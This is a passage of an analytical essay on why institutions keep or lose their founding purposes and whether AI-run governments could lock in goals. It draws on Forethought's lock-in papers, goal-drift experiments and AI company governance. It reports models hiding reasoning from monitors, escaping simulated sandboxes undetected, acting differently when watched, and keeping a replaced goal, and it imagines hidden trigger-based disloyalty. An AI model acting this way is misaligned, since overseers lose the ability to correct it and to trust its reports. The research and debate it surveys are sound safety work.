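Before 2025, a writer could have explained the Hudson's Bay Company's long life by its willingness to move from furs to department stores. After the company failed, a writer could use the same stores to explain the failure, because shoppers had deserted them and the company had borrowed heavily. A theory that fits either outcome would not have helped the directors predict which one to expect.

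The Hudson's Bay Company is more informative when compared with the East India Company, another English trading company that governed land under a royal charter. The East India Company stopped trading but continued to govern until the Crown took over. The Hudson's Bay Company gave up governing and remained in business, closing its last stores 151 years after Parliament dissolved the East India Company. Its history shows that a chartered company could hand over a territory and survive. The comparison cannot prove that trading is safer than ruling, because it covers only two companies, which worked on different continents among very different populations.

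### Faithful and good survivors

Unlike institutions that failed early, survivors can also commission histories of their own origins, written by people who know what the institution became. Venetian chroniclers described their people as free from the beginning, although early Venice belonged to the Byzantine Empire. When an institution's work changes, its members can describe the founding purpose more broadly until it covers whatever they now do, so that the purpose also appears to have lasted.

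Sometimes the losers' version of events survives only in records kept by the people who defeated them. Much of what the Templars supposedly believed comes from confessions that their interrogators extracted. A charter or deed from the time of the founding partly protects against distortion, because readers can compare it with later claims. For example, Charles II's charter for the Hudson's Bay Company shows that the company, which later ran department stores, was founded as a trading monopoly.

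Selection may even favour institutions that abandon their purpose. Tim Lenton, who worked on the study with Scheffer, said in Washington State University's account that some societies lived much longer by surviving crises, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". If institutions that refuse to change are more likely to die, those willing to become something else will be overrepresented among the survivors. A list of old institutions would then make mission drift look more common than it was among all institutions, or even look like good management.

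Survival is also a poor measure of how well an institution treated people. The East India Company kept its revenue up during the Bengal famine, which harmed the peasants who paid it. The BBC article notes that many premodern states were predatory and that their end was not necessarily bad. It cites an estimate that inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the way to the theoretical maximum, at which one person would own the entire surplus. *The people's history of collapse*, which discusses Kemp's work, adds that collapse could mean the end of slavery for many poor people, though it could be disastrous for a region that depended on distant trade for food.

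The people who benefited from an empire were more likely to be able to write, so their accounts of its fall may exaggerate how bad the fall was for everyone else. If we measure a regime's success by how long it lasted, we also count it as successful when its subjects may have reasonably hoped it would end.

### Evidence that does not depend on survival

The long-lived cases are still useful, because a single survivor can refute a claim that something is impossible. The papacy shows that an elective office can last for many centuries, and the printers' union showed that a large organisation can keep real elections for decades, but neither example shows how often others succeed.

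Historians can also compare one institution with itself before and after a change. After the Act of 1547, an English king's death no longer stopped his subjects' lawsuits. The country, the courts and the Crown were the same, so the difference probably came from the statute. The comparison would be just as informative if the monarchy had ended a century later. The papacy allows a similar comparison, because the rules of the locked conclave came into force in the 1270s, lapsed and later returned. Long vacancies disappeared after the rules were introduced and came back when they lapsed.

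These comparisons work best when the records show each step between cause and effect. Daepp and colleagues can say how many companies disappeared, but not why a particular board agreed to a merger. The letters of the East India Company's directors and the complaints of Mir Qasim show who wanted what, who could stop them and what they did next. With these records, a reader can trace how private trade led to war in Bengal without assuming that the Company was typical. Other things may still have changed at the same time. For example, the monarch's power shrank while Parliament was protecting officials from being dismissed when the monarch died.

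Comparing similar institutions can then test whether the same mechanism worked elsewhere, provided the cases are not chosen by how they ended. The two East India companies support the idea that armed traders tend to become governments. The Hudson's Bay Company is a partial exception, because it had a territory and gave it up. Genoa supports the idea that rules for sharing office can calm rival families. It also lasted seven centuries without Venice's rules, so a republic did not need those particular rules to survive that long.

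## Whether an AI ruler would keep its founding purpose

Institutions have preserved their founders' words long after the founders died. The Franciscans still had Francis's Rule after his death, but they could not ask him what it meant, so Pope Gregory IX decided. In *AGI and Lock-in*, published by Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove this limit. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. With AGI, they think, people could build an institution that pursued almost any chosen purpose for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They do not claim that anyone will.

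### From a text to a stored mind

Writing preserves only a little of what its author thought. Nobody can now find out what the Bible's writers would have said about later technologies. A stored mind could answer such questions. Founders might copy their own brains into software, if that becomes possible, or spend a long time explaining their purpose to an AI and working through unusual cases until it could answer on their behalf.

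The stored mind must then survive copying, and this is the best-supported part of the argument. Suppose a computer holds one digit of the founders' instructions, and each new copy has a 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong. After 266 copies, one for each handover in the papacy, the chance that no error has occurred is about 7 per cent. Suppose instead that the computer keeps five copies and, in each round, resets them all to the majority value. The digit is lost only if at least three copies fail in the same round, which happens about once in 100,000 rounds. The digit then has about a 99.7 per cent chance of surviving all 266 rounds.

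Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and taking the most common answer. A calculation of *w* steps then needs roughly *w* log *w* steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the work per step. This assumes that errors are independent, but a meteorite that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would also keep copies in many places.

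The institution also needs staff who share its goal. Human officials have families, ambitions and opinions, whereas AI systems could in principle have no goal except the institution's. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, a difficulty known as the alignment problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that the founders would need to solve only an easy version of it, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough and a dominant institution could study each system for as long as necessary. The founders might also accept an AI that only mostly shared their values, since the alternative is generations of human successors who would each change those values a little.

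Finally, somebody has to apply the purpose to new cases. When a hard one came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original mind, which had had no chance to change, and tell it only what it needed to know. It could start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them argue. If their answers depended on the order, or if a less-informed copy rejected an accurate summary of what a better-informed one wanted, the institution would suspect drift. It would often return AI systems doing routine work to a tested state. Systems that needed long experience would work under supervisors that had less of it. (If AI systems can suffer, such treatment might be a serious wrong, as the essay acknowledges.)

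### Four reasons governments have changed

The essay lists four things that have made past governments unstable. One is foreign intervention, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years when Germany lost the Second World War. A world government would not face this threat, because there would be no foreign states to intervene.

A government can lose its founding purpose when its ruler ages and dies, because the new leader may have different views. AI systems do not age, and copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins.

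New technology can also favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. This source of change would end once a civilisation had invented everything important. It might end sooner if one power were so far ahead that no invention could help a rival catch up.

The last cause is rebellion. A coup succeeds when soldiers or officials join it or stand aside, and AI staff who shared the institution's goal would do neither. Rebels without such help would face overwhelming force and close surveillance. The essay estimates that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's. If prices fell as the essay predicts, a government could afford an AI to watch every citizen.

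Being software protects an AI ruler only from ageing. Protection from coups depends on solving the alignment problem, and protection from foreigners and their inventions depends on dominating the world. An AI that governed one country among many could still lose a war, or its citizens could be attracted to a neighbour's way of life. Its position would be closer to Venice's in 1797 than to that of the institution in the essay.

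### Reloading the founder

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, applies the argument to a constitution. A dominant power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, give the AGI control of the police and army, and store copies of the AGI. Later AIs would learn and change as they worked, so the government would periodically reload the original to check that they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could "conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them directly". He thinks two countries could also make a treaty last this way, if each could verify what the other's AIs were built to do.

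English colleges had a similar check in the visitor, an inspector who was sometimes the founder himself. Reloading the first AGI to check its successors would be like keeping the founder as visitor permanently. It would show whether a successor had departed from the original, but not whether the original had been wrong. The Bishop of Chester was in a comparable position at Manchester when he inspected himself. If the first AGI misunderstood the constitution, every reloaded copy would misunderstand it in the same way and approve of successors that did too.

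MacAskill also imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. This example is less convincing than the one about the constitution. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person might come into conflict, each wanting its own happiness. Stalin had murdered his rivals, so his copies would have good reason to fear one another. An AI built to serve a constitution need not have this problem.

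A government would not need perfect stability from the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a regime that is secure for 10 years uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, then 40, and so on. If it had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage, its chance of lasting all ten stages, or 10,230 years, would be about 35 per cent. At that rate, it would still fail eventually. To last indefinitely, it would have to keep reducing the risk at each stage, even though each stage was twice as long as the last.

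### Safety in not learning

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly. It does not stop a mind that learns from changing, because learning is supposed to change it even when its programs run correctly. If an AI's values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, new experience may alter them. Its goals also depend on other ideas, so an AI told to protect "the nation" may learn things that change its concept of a nation.

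Finnveden and his co-authors accept that they cannot rule this out, but they think an institution could more likely than not remove almost any internal source of drift. The surest method they describe is for the institution to limit what it learns. It could train simple AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep everyone away from them. It could stop philosophical inquiry, and then technological and social change, so that it never met a case its founders had not considered. Even an incoherent set of values could last if nobody was allowed to examine it.

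The institution in the essay would be deliberately rigid. The caretaker of a waqf had to follow an old deed while his city changed. The institution would avoid that problem by stopping its society from changing. If it failed, it would be like March's simulated organisation without turnover, whose rules fitted its changing world no better than chance. Stagnation could also be fatal in the very long run, because a civilisation that gave up technology too early could not leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

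The essay does not recommend this. It suggests that it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that its founders had approved, such as voting or moral reflection. It also acknowledges that careful reflection might lead very different institutions to the same conclusions, in which case only those that refused to reflect could preserve whatever values they started with.

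### How much does death matter?

The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Writing on Econlib (2005), he said that totalitarian states need successors who still believe, but while freer countries exist, they must let future leaders learn about the outside world or fall dangerously behind, and this exposure demoralises those leaders. He concluded that the great technological danger was anything that helped solve the problem of succession, and the great political danger was movement towards world government.

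The estimate that ageless dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average seems to point the other way. Forethought's essay attributes it to Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future. His analysis was unpublished when the essay cited it.

Caplan and Sandberg could both be right, because a few very long reigns can occur even when the average gain is small. If nine dictators in ten fell to coups or revolts before they grew old, and the tenth stayed for another forty years, the average gain would be four years. Stalin and Mao were among the few who kept power until they died, and the Soviet Union and China changed course afterwards. Caplan is concerned with rulers like them, who had already dealt with their rivals.

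Sandberg's figure also reflects a world in which dictators still depend on generals who can overthrow them. It is good evidence that agelessness alone would not make most rulers permanent. It is much weaker evidence about a ruler with an army of loyal machines, because ending both coups and ageing would prolong a ruler's time in power far more than ending either alone.

### Rot and competition

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality leads to stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he observed that firms, clubs, cities and nations are also roughly immortal, but their values often change greatly. Programmers also know that software "rots" even though it does not die.

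In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson describes how software rots. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, parts that were once separate come to depend on one another, which makes each further change harder. A thorough reorganisation helps for a while, but people eventually discard almost every large system and write a new one. Hanson sees the same pattern in legal codes, which grow more tangled until someone like Justinian simplifies them. He thinks it also affects empires and old firms, which grow more slowly than young firms. He worries that a world government would rot too, with no rivals to replace it.

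The comparison with software is good, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Hanson's. Software rots because people change it to keep up with the world around it. An exact copy of an old program still does what it always did, though it may no longer be useful. An AI-run institution could therefore avoid rot by not adapting, but this would make it rigid. If it did adapt, its staff would have to manage the growing complexity, and nobody knows whether AI programmers would do this much better than human ones.

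Hanson's other objection is that a world of immortals could still be competitive. Bacteria compete fiercely, and until recently biologists thought they were immortal. He argued that MacAskill's case required one power with stable values to take over everything, and that the only plausible route MacAskill had offered was an AI improving itself extremely fast, which Hanson considers unlikely. MacAskill's 2025 essay partly answers this by suggesting that a country with a small lead in AI could quickly make it decisive, and that several powers could hold their positions indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. Neither is certain, but his argument no longer depends on a single AI rapidly improving itself.

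In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson later wrote that he had missed "the most worrisome scenario", a world government that was competent and had bad values. He had worried mostly about governments that decayed, but decay at least limits how long a bad government can last.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, objects instead that no government has ever had much central control over culture. Even if engineers gave AI systems exactly the values they wanted, he argues, cultural and evolutionary pressures could still greatly change a civilisation's values. He expects some forms of lock-in but doubts the extreme ones. The usury ban supports his argument, since the Church relaxed it only after lending at interest had become ordinary. But popes needed confessors and laypeople to cooperate. A government that did not depend on its subjects would be less affected by cultural change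 among them, unless rival AI systems were also competing for power.

### Agents that forget what they are for

These arguments concern machines that nobody has built, but researchers have tested whether current AI agents keep to a goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund called Apex Capital. They instructed each model at the start either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then traded through several simulated quarters while receiving news articles and emails that favoured the other goal. None of these messages directly ordered it to change.

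They scored drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. An agent that put 80 per cent of its money into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 per cent with it scored 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. They tested four models, using 20 random variations of each setup. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to seek profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Much firmer wording, which described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal", greatly reduced the drift.

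Agents had more difficulty when they had to set a goal aside and return to it later. In another test, they were told to pursue profit temporarily and then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, some of which had 64 such rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold. In general, the agents were worse at undoing old investments than at choosing new ones.

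Length alone did not seem to cause the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated one token, the agents mostly drifted much less. When they filled the record with examples of the agent replying in gibberish, drift increased with the number of examples. They concluded that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

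*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Under the original kind of pressure, they showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. When each model instead took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Some others recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. In the hardest version, where the models took over after a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

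Menon and colleagues saw the opposite failure when they rewrote the official instructions halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, like a government that ignores a valid constitutional amendment because it has always done things differently. Precedent can apparently outweigh instructions, leading an AI either to drift from a purpose that still applies or to keep pursuing one that its makers have replaced.

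These results partly support the plan to restore an original copy, because a fresh copy would not remember its predecessor's mistakes. But it would have to learn what had happened since it last ran, and its records might be the work of a drifted predecessor, like those that misled the newer models.

The same team also tested agents that ranked patients in a simulated emergency room. Their instructions told them to put insured patients first, while messages and patients' deaths put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models resisted this pressure and recovered from an inherited record better than they had in the trading test. The scoring counted moving a dying uninsured patient to the front of the queue as drift, so an agent could keep its purpose perfectly and still be one that few people would want running a hospital.

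An AI's drift from its goal may also have a limit. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift settled at a stable level in long conversations, and that simple reminders of the goal lowered that level. Repair also lowered the level of drift in the calculation for papal handovers.

This evidence can't show what an AI would do over a thousand years. Even the longest runs in the first study, at over 100,000 tokens, were very short by comparison, and both studies offered a choice between two simple goals. Those goals came from written instructions, whereas the founders of an AI-run institution would probably want to train theirs into the system. The models are also old for the field. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. The improvement between the two studies suggests that the simplest kind of drift is fixable. It is less reassuring about goals that pass from one AI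 to another, as they would have to many times if an institution kept improving its systems.

### Can anyone check?

The plan for preserving an AI ruler's purpose depends on detecting drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose two main methods: testing copies of the AI in realistic simulations, including crises in which it would benefit from disloyalty, and examining its internal workings. They expect both to be possible eventually for an institution willing to spend heavily on them.

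Behavioural tests could miss an AI's hidden disloyalty. An AI could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the two prime factors of a particular enormous number, and only then turn against the institution. Multiplying two enormous primes is easy, but finding them from the product can be practically impossible, so testers who did not know the factors could never produce that situation. Error correction would then preserve the disloyalty along with everything else. To find it, the testers would have to understand the AI's internal workings.

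Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning that models write down while they work. On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that this was becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved". The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

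According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

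In another test, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off refused to try in 64 per cent of all its trials. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts it did make succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

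Models may also notice when someone is testing them. Menon and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their agents' transcripts, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute found models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. This could weaken a safeguard in the Forethought essay, which treats an AI's attempt to work out whether it is being tested as a red flag. If loyal systems also try to work this out, the red flag cannot distinguish them from disloyal ones. Good behaviour is also weaker evidence of loyalty if the AI may have behaved well because it thought it was being tested.

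The essay's answer is that if the testers are at least as capable as the AI they are testing, they should notice and remove whatever would give the test away. They could also examine the AI's internal computations directly, which the institute's findings about written reasoning do not cover. An institution that never upgraded its AI could study one design for as long as it liked. But developers today keep building more capable systems, and the institute's evidence suggests that some of the easiest ways of checking them are getting worse.

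### An exact copy and a new case

An AI ruler with perfect storage and perfect loyalty would still have to decide what its founding purpose requires. Storing the founder's mind would sometimes help a great deal. The founder of the free ferry, for example, could have told her wardens what to do about the bridge.

But she might never have thought about it, in which case her answer would be a new decision and might depend on how the wardens described the bridge. The Forethought essay gives, as one example of a goal that might be preserved, that future decisions should be made democratically. Suppose people can later copy their minds, and a rich man makes a million copies of himself. Founders who wrote "one person, one vote" had no view on whether each copy should get a vote. Restored copies of those founders could discuss the question and take a majority vote. This would remove chance differences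 between their answers, but it would not show that the founders had held the winning view all along.

MacAskill's own example shows how hard it is to tell drift from learning. In 1791 Madison argued that Congress had no constitutional power to create a national bank, and Hamilton disagreed. Both had helped to write and defend the Constitution only a few years earlier. In 1816, as president, Madison signed the charter of a second national bank because he accepted that years of practice had settled the constitutional question. A copy of Madison made in 1791 would have said that he had drifted, though Madison himself thought he had learned something.

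## What human members did that an AI-run institution would lack

The charter of the Second Bank of the United States, which Madison signed in 1816, took effect because judges, clerks and voters went along with it. Rulers have always needed such cooperation, and people have sometimes refused it. A government staffed by AI systems that shared its goal would not face such refusals, so its subjects would lose whatever protection those refusals gave them.

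### States and companies as machines

In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) argues that people have lived under artificial agents for centuries. He means modern states and corporations, which people built to do what no individual could and may no longer fully control. He starts from Hobbes's artificial man and treats the state as an agent because it can act on a superhuman scale, though he does not think it is intelligent. Its machinery is supposed to work even when a fool is in charge.

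Runciman likens modern states and companies to robots, but not ancient Rome, because the modern institutions follow a blueprint that works in places as different as Denmark and South Korea, while older ones were hard to transplant. On his view, then, medieval Venice is a weaker precedent for AI than a modern company. He also accepts that states and corporations have never entirely escaped "their human origins and make-up", although he thinks AI may change that.

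A critic could reply that this second concession undermines the comparison, because a state's soldiers, unlike the parts of a watch, can refuse to march. If people have kept states under control partly through such refusals, their experience with states may be a poor guide to controlling machines.

In *Artificial Persons in the AI Age*, published on Oxford Law Blogs, University of Auckland law professor Susan Watson argues that company directors already set aside much of their own morality at work, because they must act in the company's interests and feel pressure to maximise its value. Replacing them with AI might therefore be only "an incremental shift". Her argument is plausible for routine decisions, such as setting a dividend, but less convincing for a crisis, when a few people may stop acting as the institution expects.

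### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why the need for human members may have mattered so much. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI staging a coup. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
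2. People keep them that way partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less visible reason is that none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike no longer stops production, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say.
4. Some systems already reward harmful behaviour, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
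5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which lets them automate more.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect decisions, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

A whole society could hand its decisions over to AI without anyone wanting that outcome, much as an institution drifts from its mission. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, so each manager has a sensible reason to hand over a little more.

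Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Most people can buy things because somebody needs their work. The researchers also argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to keep people from losing influence. People who owned nothing could lose theirs even if every system did what its owner wanted.

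One objection is that rulers have often treated the people they needed very badly. Runciman mentions the slaves who built the Egyptian pyramids, whose masters used them much like building materials. The East India Company needed Bengal's peasants but still taxed them through a famine. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that past systems did abhorrent things, but say the ones that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Collapse can take a very long time, however, and the Company governed Bengal for another 88 years after the famine. Being needed seems to protect people mainly when they can withhold what the ruler needs.

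Another objection is that good institutions may outlast the need that supported them. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and many of them are autocratic, which fits the argument. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. This is encouraging, though Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, police and army.

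*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. A society with mass unemployment might instead have riots, bankruptcies or bans that halt the progress. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that people might grow richer while losing influence. If welfare payments rose every year, many might see no reason to rebel until they no longer could.

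The disagreement is largely about whether a well-designed purpose can replace a government's dependence on its citizens. An AI government that reliably served its citizens would not have to need them. But if its purpose were wrong, or somebody changed it, the citizens could not withhold anything it needed.

### When members refused

Because cardinals deserted Urban VI in 1378, he lost the obedience of much of Europe. In 1642 English officials and soldiers had to choose between Charles I and a Parliament that claimed to act for the Crown, and enough chose Parliament to defeat him. In 1857 many of the East India Company's Indian soldiers turned against it, and the next year the Company lost its power to govern India.

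None of these refusals was simply a defence of the public. The cardinals were protecting their own privileges and split the Church. The English Civil War killed tens of thousands of people. In 1857, rebels massacred British civilians, British troops took revenge on Indian civilians, and India got a new foreign ruler instead of independence.

Human members also carried out the abuses. Indian soldiers conquered much of the subcontinent for the East India Company, and its officials extracted taxes from famine survivors. An AI staff with no fortunes to make would not have traded duty-free at the nawab's expense or taken presents after Plassey. Replacing human members with AI would remove some common motives for abuse, but also the chance that members would refuse to take part.

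Engineers could train AI officials to refuse unlawful orders, and current models already turn down some requests. But people differ from one another in a way that copies of one system may not. Suppose a ruler needs 100 officials to carry out an unlawful order, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 per cent, and on average five will. If the officials are copies that always decide alike, there is a 95 per cent chance that nobody refuses. (The other 5 per cent of the time they all do, which would stop the order completely.)

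Human officials influence one another, and a ruler can usually replace five of them. Still, if a few refuse an order, that can alert everyone else that something is wrong. An institution that restored an AI from a stored copy whenever the AI departed from its instructions would treat a refusal as drift and remove the warning too.

### Checks that people could build in

Death and desertion limited human rulers, though nobody designed them to. The founders of an AI-run institution would have to design substitutes, and the older institutions tried several.

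Fixed terms worked well in Venice, where senior ministers had to step down after six months. But after the council closed its membership, these posts rotated among the same families. A fixed term would limit an AI ruler even less if a fresh copy of it took over when the term ended. For the limit to work, the successor would have to be a different system, chosen by somebody other than the outgoing ruler.

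A great advantage of a charter that expires unless somebody renews it is that inaction ends the ruler's power. The decree *Frequens*, by contrast, required popes to call councils, so they could defeat it by doing nothing. The East India Company had to ask Parliament for more time every twenty years, and Parliament usually took something away in return. But James I had deleted the Company's original time limit, and Parliament kept renewing its power to govern while it conquered most of India. An AI that controlled the police could also ignore the expiry date. Its founders might therefore build machines that stop unless people outside the government enter a new key every few years, but those people would then need protection from bribes and threats.

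The check that most clearly worked was an outside body's power to dissolve the ruler. Parliament took away the East India Company's territories and later dissolved it. Parliament had its own revenue and could rely on the Crown's forces. The Council of Basel had neither an army nor enough support from kings, and the pope it deposed stayed in office until he died. The power can also be abused, as when a king who wanted money pushed a pope into dissolving the Templars. A world government run by AI would have no foreign state to restrain it, so any outside body with this power would have to be one that the government did not supply, staff or police.

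Letting humans amend an AI ruler's purpose would protect against rigidity. English courts could redirect a failed charity's money under cy-près, while many waqf caretakers had to follow deeds that no longer made sense. But members can also use their power over the rules to exclude others, as those of Venice's Great Council began to do in 1297, so the people a change would harm need a part in approving it. They also need independent information. The East India Company's directors in London had the right to overrule their officials in India but got most of their information from them, and voters who relied on an AI government for their news would be in a similar position.

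### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

AI companies have adopted some of these devices for their own governance. The companies do not yet govern countries, but they decide what their systems are trained to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives the purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

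To protect this purpose, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which pursues an aim rather than the benefit of particular people, much as a charitable waqf did. The trust holds one special share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trustees choose new trustees themselves and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. This resembles how Venice's nobles chose their replacements, except that trustees cannot leave their seats to their sons.

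A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, enough to elect the other three directors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the share sale had closed, so this structure is now in force.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's control can outlast the founders'.

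The trust influences the company mainly by choosing directors. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law specialist interviewed by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, called the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Gibbon made a similar complaint about Roman emperors.

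Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that amendments to the arrangement normally require agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust agreement was still private in October 2026, so outsiders could not check the exact terms.

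The share sale brought in new voters. Employees other than the founders now have a class of shares that votes only on certain matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Requiring two groups to agree is safer than trusting one. But both groups work for the company the trust is meant to restrain, and the founders can outvote the public shareholders, who hold the other 49.9 per cent of the general vote.

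### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation owns 26 per cent of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, adds that a special share would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold its whole stake.

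The Foundation has strong formal powers, but mostly the same people sit on its board and the company's. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the arrangement after one year, reports that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors are not also directors of the company. The other nine have to oversee themselves, much as the Bishop of Chester had to inspect himself.

Changing this arrangement involves several parties. Under Delaware's general corporate law, a board must approve an amendment to a company's charter before shareholders vote on it, and the Foundation chooses OpenAI's board. Some of the safeguards are also in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said he had secured concessions to ensure that charitable assets are used for their intended purpose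 and that safety is given priority. OpenAI would need his office's agreement to loosen those terms. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI sought that agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

California's attorney general supervises OpenAI from outside the company, and Anthropic's 2023 account of its trust mentions no such supervisor. The state's voters can replace him, so OpenAI does not control turnover in his office. But the supervision can be only as strict as his successors and the state's politics allow.

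OpenAI's earlier structure failed its best-known test in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees, many of whom had a financial stake in the company's success, revolted, and investors applied pressure. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, so it is unclear whether the board was defending the founding purpose.

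OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but they could not run the company without its staff, most of whom threatened to quit unless he was reinstated. If AI systems did most of the staff's work, a similar revolt would be much less likely to reverse a board's decision. Employees would also find it harder to stop a chief executive whom the board was unwilling to dismiss.
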